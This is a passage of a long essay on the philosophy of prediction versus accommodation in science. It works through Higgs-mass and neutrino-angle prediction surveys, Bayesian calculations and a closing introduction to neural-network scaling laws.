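Astronomers tested the assumption that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus by looking for the planet with a telescope. They found Neptune, and the orbit that had been a problem for Newton's laws became evidence for them. They also searched for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, but did not find it, so the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion remained unexplained. Kennedy and Thorndike tested the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction, and their result did not match what contraction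 alone predicted.

No collider can make such a check on σ. *Implications of the complex Singlet field for Noncommutative Geometry model* (2017) says only that the model with σ "can accommodate" a Higgs mass of about 125 GeV, and reports better results if σ is a complex field, which adds another choice for theorists to make. The top quark's mass offers a partial test, because it also depends on the n that fixes the Higgs mass. The 2012 calculation got the top quark's mass wrong by a few per cent. Unless someone detects σ, or derives n from something other than the Higgs mass, the 125.5 GeV figure is almost no evidence for the underlying geometry.

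## Whether predicting a value counts for more than fitting it afterwards

Shaposhnikov and Wetterich published a Higgs mass of about 126 GeV three years before physicists at the LHC announced the particle's discovery. Chamseddine and Connes arrived at 125.5 GeV after the announcement. Both numbers agree with the measurement, but most people would give more credit to the earlier one. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone used it to build the theory, which is called *accommodation*.

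Philosophers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result counts for more than fitting it afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes "impress the ignorant vulgar" but that scientists should not make much of them.

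### Unknown results and unused results

Popper and Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the result when the theory was proposed, a standard philosophers call *temporal novelty*. By this standard, Einstein's theory gets no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had measured the unexplained motion decades earlier. If they had first measured it in 1920, the same 43 arcseconds would have counted in full. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls it absurd that the strength of evidence should depend on when it was discovered.

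In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that the theory was built to solve. In his main example, Mercury's orbit, he argued only that Einstein had not used the observed figure to construct his theory. This is a different claim, because Einstein could have wanted to explain the figure without using it. Michael Gardner separated the two ideas in 1982, and most philosophers have since preferred the second. On this view, a result is *use-novel* for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, whether or not anyone already knew it. Worrall developed this version from the late 1970s on.

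Worrall also had a historical argument against temporal novelty. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a French Academy competition. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disk, which seemed ridiculous. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Worrall found that the judges paid much more attention to Fresnel's account of the fringes at the edge of a straight obstacle, which were already well known, than to the spot, although the usual account is that the spot converted physicists to the wave theory.

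Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that use-novelty is harder to check than temporal novelty. Anyone can compare the date of a theory with the date of a measurement, but only the theorist knows which results she had in mind, and she may have adjusted her theory to them without noticing. Schindler uses this difficulty against Worrall. If using a result to construct a theory spoils that result as a test, then a result that nobody had yet obtained is the safest kind, because nobody could have used it. This is a good practical reason to care about dates, even though an old result that the theorist did not use is just as good a test.

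Douglas and Magnus also describe a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the outcome, publishes a "prediction" and then runs the experiment again in public. Most people would call this fraud. If fitting a theory to a known result supported it as much as predicting the result, her lie would be irrelevant to how well the result supports her theory.

### What a success tells us about the predictor

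Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with an example about coin tosses. In the first case, a subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, then reads back the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. In the second, a subject writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out as written. People told Maher that they would put the probability of heads on the hundredth toss at about 1/2 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second.

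His explanation is that the successful predictor probably has a reliable method. Let R be the claim that the method always works, and suppose that the only alternative is guessing. After *k* correct predictions, the odds on R are

P(R) / P(not R) × 2ᵏ

Even if someone initially gives only one chance in a million to R, the hypothesis that a subject has a reliable method of prediction, 99 correct predictions raise the odds on R to about 6 × 10²³ to 1. The subject who read back the results would have matched them with or without a reliable method, so that match does not change the odds on R.

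By the same formula, one success can establish little about a method. Ten correct tosses would raise the odds on R only to about 1 in 1,000. A correct prediction that covers one two-hundredth of the range thought possible, like the pendulum's 2.00 seconds, provides as much evidence as between seven and eight correct tosses. One such success gives people some reason to trust a theorist's methods, but not much if they started out very doubtful.

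Maher thought chemists had reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in a table and claimed that three gaps in it belonged to undiscovered elements, whose properties he described. Other chemists were sceptical. After gallium and scandium were discovered and filled two of the gaps, they expected the third element to be found too. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler found that element, germanium. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 could not by itself have changed so many minds, so the chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the new evidence.

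Another explanation is that the 62 known elements supported the claim that chemical properties recur in a pattern but did not test the claim that a gap means a missing element. The two new elements were the first successes for that second claim. Historians and philosophers also disagree about whether the new elements impressed chemists more than the table's success with the old ones, and Douglas and Magnus consider the question unsettled.

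Marc Lange changed the coin story so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both subjects expect the pattern to continue. We then trust both about equally, no matter which of them saw the tosses first. Lange concludes that the original story depends on the sequence looking like an *arbitrary conjunction*, a list of claims in which evidence for one gives no support to the others. When someone correctly predicts an irregular sequence, we suspect that the tosses are connected after all, but we don't need a successful prediction to reveal a pattern we can already see.

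Lange argues that theorists who accommodate evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. His example is Lorentz's contraction, because evidence for either the contraction or Lorentz's theory of electricity gave no support to the other. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) replies that Maher has found no scientifically important way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

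### Forced fits and overfitted curves

Peter Lipton argues that a theorist who knows the result she has to get may force her theory or her auxiliary assumptions to give it, even if that makes the explanation worse. She has no reason to do this if she doesn't know the result. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few of them proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which nobody would have proposed without knowing the result.

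The flaw in negative weight may be obvious without knowing when chemists thought of it, but Lipton argues that scientists judge the coherence of theories imperfectly, especially their own. If a theorist already knew the answer, that is a further reason to suspect that the theory may contain a forced step nobody has spotted.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make a similar argument about curves. Penny Predictor fits a curve to part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator fits hers to all of it. If Annie's curve follows the random errors in the data, it will do badly on new data, and she can't tell this from how well it fits the data she has. Penny's successful predictions are evidence that her curve doesn't follow the errors.

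However, the argument applies only when we know little about the two curves. If Penny and Annie propose the same curve, or if we can calculate an Akaike score for each, Hitchcock and Sober think that knowing whether a curve was predicted or fitted adds nothing. They also give an example of harmless accommodation. Marsha holds a tape measure against her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She is right to believe this, even though she built her hypothesis to fit the reading. Douglas and Magnus accept the example but doubt that a formula can generally replace prediction, because the Akaike criterion holds only under certain assumptions that scientists may be unable to check.

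Barnes thinks a theorist's reasons for endorsing a theory matter more than how she built it. He imagines choosing between two financial advisers whose theories both explain the price changes of the past five years. One published his theory before those five years and the other afterwards. The early adviser could not have relied on the prices, so he must have had other reasons, such as beliefs about how markets work. When the prices match his theory, they support those beliefs as well as the theory. The later adviser may have had equally good reasons, but she may also have endorsed her theory only because it fitted the prices. Barnes's argument works best for people who depend on experts, since someone who could examine both advisers' reasons directly would have less need to infer them.

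### Only theory and data

Many philosophers reject the idea that a theory's history could matter. George Schlesinger wrote in 1987 that the support for a postulate depends on its content and on the evidence, not on when somebody thought of it. Barnes calls the opposing position "biographicalism", because it would require scientists to know about a theorist's life before they could judge her theory, though most never see the notebooks that would tell them.

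In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes explained why prediction might seem better than it is. People who propose a hypothesis before the data arrive usually have some independent reason for it. That reason and the data together make a strong case, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data to support it. If the early hypothesis was a mere guess, Keynes said, happening to come before the data adds nothing to its value.

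Colin Howson gave this a Bayesian form. Suppose two theories are equally probable beforehand. One entails the observed value, and the other has a free parameter that is set to match it. The adjusted version of the second theory claims more than the general version, because it also specifies the parameter, so it must have been less probable from the start. It is therefore less probable than its rival after the observation too, regardless of whether the theory or the measurement came first and what the theorist intended. The same reasoning applies to the theorist whose constant could have given any value from 0 to 50.

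Howson mainly attacked the extreme claim that evidence used to build a theory gives it no support at all. Ronald Giere had defended this claim by arguing that such evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates the average of her pupils' test scores. Her method would have produced a matching average for any set of scores, but an incorrect average would not have matched them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that if the extreme claim were true, a scientist who revised a successful theory to cover one more result while keeping its old successes would leave it with no support, because the new version would have been built to fit all of them.

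Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent data that confirm it. Data collected before the hypothesis existed are less likely to have been faked to support it. He thinks this applies especially to politically disputed fields such as climate science, where critics cannot reasonably claim that old records were falsified to suit a later model. His point is sound, but it concerns only the honesty of the data, and a theorist can still force a theory to fit honest data. It also matters little when the people who measure a value have no stake in the theory.

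The two sides now disagree less than they seem to. Maher, Lange, Lipton, and Hitchcock and Sober all treat prediction as a sign of some other good feature in a theory or its author, and Dellsén says the same of accommodation. Robin Collins, who argued against the value of prediction in a paper, conceded that we can learn something about a theory from the fact that it predicted its data. The disagreement is mostly about how much we can still learn from this once we have fully examined the theory and data. Roger White thinks we can always learn something more, because even well-informed scientists can't be sure how reliable their own methods are.

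For a precise number, an early date is most useful as protection against alternatives that the theorist tried and never published.

### What scientists and patients think

Schindler asked 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science which is better evidence for a theory: new phenomena that it correctly predicted, known phenomena that it explains, or neither. All had a PhD or were working towards one.

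| Answer | Natural scientists (214) | Social scientists (278) | Philosophers (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

Schindler reads this as a small majority of natural scientists and philosophers in favor of predictivism. The majority is fragile, since with 214 answers the sampling error on 54.7 per cent is about seven points either way, and only about 44 per cent of all 492 scientists chose prediction. Schindler recruited participants through email lists, social media and heads of department, and he acknowledges that respondents may be unusually interested in such questions.

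The wording also leaves out use-novelty, which is whether the evidence was used in building the theory. A physicist might think that Mercury's orbit supports relativity as strongly as any new discovery would, but that results a theory was tuned to fit don't support it at all. That physicist would have no obvious answer to give. Schindler omitted the distinction on purpose, partly because he feared that participants would not understand what it means to use evidence in this way.

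He also asked about ad hoc hypotheses. About a quarter of the scientists in each group said that nobody should ever use them, and fewer than a fifth had no concerns about them. Most would allow them under certain conditions, such as when no alternative exists or when the author openly labels them as ad hoc. About 60 per cent in each group agreed that a lack of independent empirical support is a sign of an ad hoc hypothesis, and over half said the same of having many free parameters.

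In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023) gave 101 people recruited online a story about a patient and two doctors. One doctor hears the symptoms, diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 out of a routine set of 20 will come back positive. The other doctor hears the same symptoms but sees the test results before diagnosing Morinus. Participants rated the probability of each disease and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their answers.

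Participants rated the doctor who made a prediction as more reliable than the one who made his diagnosis afterwards (p = 0.003). They also gave his diagnosis a higher probability, but the difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests (p = 0.019 and p = 0.068). When explaining their probabilities in writing, 29 people favored the prediction, 13 favored the diagnosis made afterwards, and 59 favored neither, mostly because both doctors had the same evidence. Some of the 13 worried that a doctor who had committed himself would look for confirmation, although every patient in the story gets the same tests.

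Someone picking three tests out of 20 at random would name the right three once in 1,140 tries, so by Maher's reasoning the prediction should have impressed people more than it did. The symptoms may have made the right tests easier to guess, though. The comparison is also imperfect because the doctors name different diseases and each participant saw both. Strittmatter and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Neither study can settle whether predictivism is correct, but together they show that it is far from a universal intuition.

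### Three ways to set a parameter

Worrall's later work offers the most useful rule for tuned numbers. He divides a theory into a core and its free parameters, and asks whether the theorist needed a result to set one of those parameters. If she did, the result supports the completed theory only if something else supports the core. He often uses the example of the wave theory of light, in which each pure color has a wavelength that the theory does not specify.

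Suppose a physicist shines a sodium lamp through two narrow slits onto a screen. The wave theory gives the distance between neighboring bright fringes as

s = λL/d

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the screen and d the distance between the slits. With L at 1 metre and d at 0.25 millimetres, she measures a spacing of 2.36 millimetres and calculates a wavelength of 590 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). If she then puts 590 back into the formula, she gets 2.36 millimetres again, just as the pendulum formula returned the period that the experimenter had used to calculate g. The agreement tests nothing, and the same is true of the Higgs mass that Chamseddine and Connes obtained by choosing *n*. (The even spacing of the fringes is a test, since no choice of wavelength would produce uneven ones.)

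Next she replaces the two slits with a single slit of width *a*. The theory now predicts a broad bright band in the middle of the screen, with a width of

w = 2λL/a

For a slit 0.10 millimetres wide and a wavelength of 590 nanometres, this gives 11.8 millimetres. Suppose she had already read 11.8 in the notebook of a colleague who measured the band last year. Her calculation still uses only the two-slit measurement, and it would have given 11.8 even if he had written 9 or 15. His measurement could have disagreed with her result, so it is a real test of the wave theory, just as Mercury's orbit was a real test of Einstein's. She may still have repeated the two-slit measurement until it gave a wavelength that suited the notebook, which is the danger that worried Lipton. A reader who suspects this should ask to see all her readings.

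The mixed case has two parameters. Glass bends blue light more than red, and physicists measure the bending by the refractive index, *n* (unrelated to Chamseddine and Connes's *n*). A simple formula that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy relates it to the wavelength:

n = A + B/λ²

A and B differ from one kind of glass to another, and the formula leaves both open. Suppose the physicist measures an index of 1.5143 for red light at 0.656 micrometres and 1.5224 for blue light at 0.486 micrometres, each with an error of 0.0001. Two readings fix two parameters:

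- B = (1.5224 − 1.5143) / (1/0.486² − 1/0.656²) = 0.00424
- A = 1.5143 − 0.00424/0.656² = 1.5044

The formula now fits both readings exactly, but it would have fitted almost any other pair too, so she has not tested it yet. It also gives a value of 1.5166 for the sodium lamp's yellow light, at 0.590 micrometres, and she has no parameter left to adjust.

Suppose she measures the yellow light and gets 1.5166 ± 0.0001. Anyone would have expected a value between those for red and blue, so the prediction was less risky than its five digits suggest. If every value in that interval was equally likely without the formula, the Bayes factor in favor of the formula is about 25, after allowing for errors in the readings used to fix A and B. A straight line between the red and blue readings would have given 1.5174, which the measurement clearly rules out.

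She could instead have fitted A and B to all three readings at once. None of the readings would then be use-novel, but they could still test the formula as well as set its parameters, as in Werndl's comparison of a straight line with a quadratic curve. Relative to the measurement errors, the misfit after the joint fit is exactly as large as the miss would have been if she had predicted the yellow value from the other two. The readings support the formula equally strongly whether she predicts the yellow value or fits it, provided that she chose the formula beforehand.

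If she had tried a dozen two-parameter formulas and kept the one that came closest to the yellow reading, her choice of formula would have improved the fit as a third parameter could. Her published equation would still contain only A and B, and nobody could tell from it that she had tried the others. If she had published the formula before anyone measured the yellow light, readers would know that she hadn't chosen it to match that measurement.

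## When many models predict the same quantity

Suppose a dozen physicists each publish a different formula for the same quantity before anyone measures it. None of them has tuned a formula to the result, but a reader who later picks the formula that fits has made the same choice as a single physicist who tried all twelve.

### Sixty predictions of one number

Suppose that 60 theorists predict the same quantity and that each prediction allows 5 per cent of the range thought possible. Suppose also that all 60 theories are worthless, so that each prediction has a 0.05 chance of containing the true value, independently of the others. The average number of hits is

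60 × 0.05 = 3

and the probability of at least one hit is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

A theory chosen before the measurement would have a 1-in-20 chance of success, but it is nearly certain that at least one of the 60 theories would succeed. Each prediction would have to allow only about 0.085 per cent of the range to reduce the chance that any of the 60 succeeds to 1 in 20.

Real predictions are seldom independent, because theorists borrow one another's methods. This dependence doesn't change the average number of hits, which stays at three, but it does change the chance of at least one hit. That chance would be 0.05 if all 60 theorists made the same prediction, and 1 if their predictions covered the whole range of possible values, which would take only 20 predictions laid end to end.

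### Ninety-six Higgs masses

The last version of Schücker's compilation, from shortly before the discovery of the Higgs boson, lists 96 predictions of the boson's mass, ranging from 109 GeV to 10¹⁸ GeV. The most precise is 161.8033989 GeV, which has the digits of the golden ratio. Schücker put a question mark under "Techniques" for this prediction, where other entries mention methods such as lattice simulations.

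The Particle Data Group, which compiles the accepted values in particle physics, now gives the Higgs mass as 125.13 ± 0.11 GeV in *Gauge and Higgs Bosons* (Takahashi and colleagues, 2026). Of the 96 predictions, 13 have no margin of error, so nobody can say whether 123 GeV, for instance, was a hit. The other 83 state an interval, and 27 of those intervals contain 125.13. One of the 27, 150 ± 36 GeV, is the range physicists had inferred from precise measurements of other particles, assuming only that the Standard Model is correct. Excluding it, because it doesn't come from a rival theory, leaves 26 hits among 82 predictions. The count is the same with the value of 125.065 GeV from CMS, one of the LHC experiments, although one interval, 134 ± 9 GeV, barely contains that value.

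The list's 26 hits can be compared with the number it would have scored if the Higgs had a different mass. It would have scored 23 at 155 GeV, 14 at 175 GeV, and 6 at 225 GeV. Its average score is about 21 over the range from 114 to 186 GeV, which earlier measurements had left open. The theorists as a group therefore did only slightly better than they would have done on average if the mass had been picked at random from that range. Schücker noted that only three gaps remained without a prediction, and the lowest began at 600 GeV, so any mass between 114 and 600 GeV would have matched at least one prediction.

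The list also makes the field's record look better than it was, because Schücker left out older predictions below 114 GeV, which experiments had already excluded, and models that contradicted other known numbers. A full list would contain the same 26 hits and more misses.

The 82 predictions are also not independent. Supersymmetry underlies 26 of the 96 entries, and one physicist, Ilia Gogoladze, is a co-author of 12. Some papers appear twice. Gogoladze, Okada and Shafi treated the Higgs as part of a force field in a fifth dimension and got 117 ± 4 GeV or 125 ± 4 GeV, depending on the energy at which that dimension curls up. Arbuzov and three colleagues gave 275 ± 25 GeV in the first version of a paper and 124 ± 10 GeV in the sixth. Froggatt and Nielsen's 2001 prediction of 121.8 ± 11 GeV includes the measured mass, but the title of their original paper gives 135 ± 9 GeV, an interval that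 starts just above it. In each case, changing an auxiliary assumption gave the same theorists another chance to be right.

### Narrow hits, wide hits and near misses

Counting hits treats all intervals alike, though some of them allow far more than others.

| Stated margin | Predictions | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 GeV or less | 22 | 3 |
| between ± 5 and ± 20 GeV | 34 | 14 |
| ± 20 GeV or more | 26 | 9 |

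The three narrow hits are 125 ± 4, 125 ± 5 and Shaposhnikov and Wetterich's 126.3 ± 2.2 GeV. If the mass were equally likely to fall anywhere from 114 to 186 GeV, as before, the 22 narrow predictions would score 1.2 hits on average. If they were independent, they would score three or more about one time in nine. Three hits is a little better than chance, but not by enough to show that any of the three theories is right.

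Meehl preferred a bold prediction that narrowly misses to a vague one that succeeds, and that preference holds for some entries in the list. The Bayes factors below compare four predictions from the list with a rival hypothesis under which every mass from 114 to 186 GeV is equally likely. The calculation uses each prediction's margin as the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

| Prediction (GeV) | Contains 125.13? | Bayes factor for the prediction |
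|---|---|---|
| 126.3 ± 2.2 | yes | 11 |
| 121.25 ± 2.25 | no, by 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 160 ± 34 | no, by 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 255 ± 145 | yes | 0.13 |

The prediction of 255 ± 145 loses support even though the measured mass fell within its range, because it gave most of its probability to masses that earlier measurements had made unlikely. The prediction of 121.25 ± 2.25 gains support despite missing. Treating each margin as a bell curve is only approximate, since many of the wide entries are really ranges with no preferred value. If 255 ± 145 is treated as a flat range from 110 to 400 GeV, it gets a factor of 0.25, which still counts against it. The same treatment would give the 160 ± 34 entry a factor of zero, which is harsh for a miss of 0.9 GeV, so the result can depend heavily on what a theorist means by the margin.

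The 125 ± 5 prediction deserves more attention than most others in the list. Kahana and Kahana published it in 1993, from a model in which the Higgs consists of two tightly bound top quarks. The same model correctly predicted the mass of the top quark, at 175 ± 5 GeV, two years before its discovery. If a worthless model has a 1-in-10 chance of getting each prediction right, it has a 1-in-100 chance of getting both, so far fewer entries in the list could have been right twice by luck. When many models predict the same quantity, it therefore makes sense to look first at those that predicted several quantities. Even so, two correct predictions with margins of 5 GeV are modest support for a claim as radical as a composite Higgs.

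### Whether rivals matter to a single theory

A theorist whose prediction matched the measurement may object that other people's mistakes can't weaken her evidence. Her prediction follows from her assumptions, whether or not anyone else has written on the subject.

We can calculate how far she is right by dividing the range of possible values into 20 equal parts. Each of the 60 theories predicts that the value lies in one part, and three theories pick each part. We assume a 1/2 chance that one of the 60 is true, shared equally among them, so each starts at 1/120. If none is true, all 20 parts are equally likely to contain the value. The measurement then falls in the part that our theorist and two others picked.

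| | Probability before | Probability of this result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 3 theories that hit | 1/120 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each of the 57 theories that missed | 1/120 | 0 | 0 |
| None of the 60 is true | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/2 |

Her theory has become 20 times as probable. If she had been the only theorist in the field, with the same starting probability of 1/120 and the result equally likely to fall in any part of the range if she was wrong, her theory would have risen to almost the same probability, about 1/7. Rival theories reduce her gain only if they predict the same value, because the probability is then divided among them. If 30 of the 60 theorists, including her, had picked the same part of the range, each of their theories would have ended at 1/33.

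The last row shows that the probability that none of the theories is true is 1/2 both before and after the measurement. With 60 theories, three were going to succeed wherever the value fell, so their success is no evidence that anyone in the field has the right idea. The measurement only shifts probability from the 57 theories that failed to the three that succeeded.

The other change is in which theories people hear about. The 57 theorists who missed have no reason to announce it, while the three who hit will mention it in talks and review articles. A reader who knows of only one of these three theories might think there is an even chance that physicists have got this quantity right, assign all of that probability to the one theory, and calculate that the hit raises it from 0.50 to 0.95. The correct figure is 0.17. She used the right Bayes factor, 20, but started from too high a probability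 because she didn't know that the even chance should be divided equally among 60 theories.

Singling out a model beforehand helps more when the choice rests on good reasons. If physicists had picked one of the 60 models at random, its successful prediction would still leave it with a probability of 1/6 for anyone who knew about the others. The random choice would protect only readers who didn't know about them from selective reporting, since those readers would have heard about the chosen model whether it succeeded or failed. But if independent evidence had already given one theory a probability of 1/4, and the other 59 had shared the remaining 1/4, the same success would have raised that theory's probability to 0.88. Keynes described this effect of independent reasons.

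Schücker singled out the range of 150 ± 36 GeV as the entry that needed the fewest assumptions. The measured mass fell within it, but the range was too wide for this to be impressive. Among the narrow predictions that proved correct, Shaposhnikov and Wetterich's had some claim to special attention in 2009, because published calculations supported their choice of sign for the effect of gravity. How much credit asymptotic safety deserves for predicting 126 GeV therefore depends on how plausible physicists found the theory before 2012, not only on how close the prediction was.

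### The third neutrino angle

The predictions in the Higgs case were spread across the whole range. Many predictions for an angle that describes neutrinos were in the wrong part of its range.

Neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another as they travel. Three angles determine how much they mix. By 2006 experimenters knew that two of them were large, about 34 and 45 degrees, but had only an upper limit on the third, θ13. To measure it, they planned to count the antineutrinos that reach a detector a kilometre or two from a nuclear reactor. The share that disappears on the way is at most sin²(2θ13).

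In *Model Predictions for Neutrino Oscillation Parameters*, Albright and Chen (2006) surveyed 63 models that gave a reasonably definite value for the angle. Half of them predicted more than about 3.5 degrees, large enough for the planned experiments to detect. Albright and Chen acknowledged that all 63 might be wrong, but thought the spread of predictions gave some indication of what to expect. That is doubtful, because the spread depends on which models physicists like to build rather than on the angle's actual value.

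Albright (2009), in *Overview of Neutrino Mixing Models and Ways to Differentiate Among Them*, extended the survey to 86 models, out of several hundred in the literature. Like Schücker, he left out models that existing data had excluded. Two thirds of the 86 predicted sin²θ13 between 0.001 and 0.05, or angles of about 2 to 13 degrees. Most of the rest predicted smaller angles, down to a tenth of a degree or exactly zero. Albright estimated in advance that about two thirds of the models would be ruled out if the reactor experiments detected nothing, and that some 10 to 20 might survive if they measured an angle.

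By 2012 four experiments had found evidence of a nonzero θ13, and Antusch (2013), in *Models for Neutrino Masses and Mixings*, gives the angle as 8.8 ± 1.0 degrees. This ruled out a large fraction of the models, including tri-bimaximal mixing, a pattern in which sin²θ12 is 1/3, θ23 is 45 degrees and θ13 is exactly zero. The pattern had matched the earlier data so well that theorists had spent years looking for symmetries that would produce it. *Theta_13* (2010), a review, notes that such symmetries often require θ13 to be zero if they are exact.

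In Albright's tables, the models based on S₃ and A₄ did worst. All seven based on S₃, the group of permutations of three objects, predict a sin²θ13 of 0.01 or less, which means a θ13 under 6 degrees. Of the seven based on A₄, a group of twelve permutations of four objects, only one gives a range that includes the measured value, from about 3 to 11 degrees. Only three of the 86 models predict a single value within the experimental error: 7.9, 8.9 and 9.3 degrees. All three are grand unified theories, which treat quarks and leptons (the family that includes electrons and neutrinos) as members of one group of particles. With 86 models in the survey, these three hits are no more remarkable than the three narrow hits on the Higgs mass.

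Models with no structure at all, an idea known as anarchy, also survived. If the numbers that determine neutrino masses are random, large angles are likely, and *Theta_13* reports that theorists expected a value near the upper limit at the time. Antusch points out that anarchy is hard to test because it predicts only probabilities. A very small angle would have counted against it, but a wide range of larger angles would have fit it about equally well.

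### Nine degrees from the quarks

One prediction from 2006 came very close. Chauhan, Picariello and colleagues, in *Quark-lepton complementarity with lepton and quark mixing data predict θ13^PMNS = (9+1−2)°*, started from a numerical curiosity. Quarks mix as well, with a largest angle (the Cabibbo angle, θ_C) of about 13 degrees, and this and the 34 degrees of the neutrinos add up to roughly 45. Chauhan and colleagues took this as a hint that the two kinds of mixing are connected. They multiplied the table of numbers that describes quark mixing by the one for neutrinos to get a combined table, and assumed that one entry of it, in the first row and third column, is zero. To a good approximation this gives

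sin θ13 = sin θ_C × sin θ′

where θ′ is an angle of the combined table. With sin θ_C at 0.2265 and θ′ at 45 degrees, θ13 comes to 9.2 degrees. The data allowed other values of θ′, and trying these gave the full range of 7 to 10 degrees.

The derivation needs at least four assumptions besides the measured angles:

- Quark and neutrino mixing are connected through the combined table, as they are in some grand unified theories.
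- The chosen entry of that table is zero.
- θ′ lies in the range that the other measured angles permit.
- Three unknown phases, which appear when one combines the two tables, are equally likely to take any value.

Chauhan and colleagues call their approach "free from any ad hoc assumptions", in contrast to another recent derivation of 9 degrees. They argue that the data favored a zero in the chosen place. But by their own calculation the entry can be zero only if θ13 is close to 9 degrees, and with the best estimate at the time it could not be zero. The data allowed the assumption but gave little reason to believe it. Theorists did like patterns with a zero in that position. Tri-bimaximal mixing has one, but in the table for the neutrinos themselves, which makes θ13 zero. Moving the zero to the combined table changes the prediction to 9 degrees, and nobody knew in 2006 which table it belonged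 in.

Still, the prediction came years before the measurement and is a modest use-novel success. The data used in the calculation already limited θ13 to about 10.3 degrees, and an interval from 7 to 10 degrees covers nearly a third of the remaining range. In sin²θ13, the quantity most surveys use, it covers almost half. The Bayes factor is therefore only about 2 or 3, before any correction for the number of other relations between quark and neutrino angles that physicists had tried.

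The idea behind this prediction has lasted better than most. Antusch describes grand unified models in which θ13 equals θ_C/√2, again 9.2 degrees, under fairly simple conditions. But theorists already knew the measured angle when they worked out those conditions, so the agreement does not count as a second successful prediction.

### Repairing the models that failed

Antusch says that the measurement ruled out many models and set off a wave of new papers, which responded in two ways. Some theorists gave up tri-bimaximal mixing and looked for other symmetries, or other ways of breaking the old ones, that give a large θ13 from the start. Others kept tri-bimaximal mixing as a first approximation and added corrections, for instance from mixing among the electron, muon and tau. At a workshop in the summer of 2012, Martin Spinrath also presented two ways of modifying the failed models. The workshop's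 talks appear in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Flavor Symmetries and Consequences in Accelerators* (Aoki, Barry and colleagues, 2012).

*Discrete Flavour Groups, θ13 and Lepton Flavour Violation* (2012) compares how well three classes of corrected models reproduce the measured angles. In typical A₄ models, the corrections to θ13 and θ12 should be about the same size. Since the measured θ12 was close to its tri-bimaximal value, θ13 should be small. In Lin's special A₄ model, the two corrections are separate, so θ13 can be large while θ12 hardly moves. Models in the third class start with θ12 at 45 degrees and need a large correction to bring it down. Lin's type reproduces the measured angles best, followed by the typical A₄ models. The third class fits worst because its values for θ12 are usually wrong.

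This ranking shows how well the models fit the measurement, not how well the measurement supports them. Each class has several adjustable corrections of similar size, and Lin's type fits best because it drops the link between θ12 and θ13 that makes the typical models fit worse. That link also made the typical models easy to refute.

Other measurements can still support the repaired models. Antusch suggests using the measured θ13 as an input and predicting what was then unknown, such as how far θ23 departs from 45 degrees, which neutrino is the heaviest, and a phase that makes neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently. The masses have only two possible orders, so about half the models would get the order right by chance. The phase can lie anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees, so a model that predicts it to within a few degrees is much less likely to be right by chance. With enough repaired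 models in print, though, some will still match it that way.

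## Predicting the exponents and losses of neural networks

Researchers who train neural networks can often check a numerical prediction within weeks, and then check it again on a larger network, whereas the physicists who predicted the Higgs mass or θ13 waited years for a measurement.

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the text before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1/8 has a loss of 2.08. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

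A *scaling law* is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. A common form is

L = E + A/X^α

where L is the loss, X the quantity that grows, E the floor that the loss approaches, and A a constant. The power α is the *scaling exponent*, which sets how fast the loss falls. If α is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the part of the loss above the floor. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as much.

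A forecaster can train some small networks, fit E, A and α to their losses, and predict the loss of a larger network she has not trained yet. She did not use the larger network's loss in the fit, so her prediction is use-novel. If it is correct, she learns that the curve continues, but not why. A theorist can instead derive α from something other than losses at different scales, such as the statistics of the training text, and compare the derived value with the measured slope. A match would be evidence about why networks improve.

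### Fitted curves from Kaplan to GPT-4

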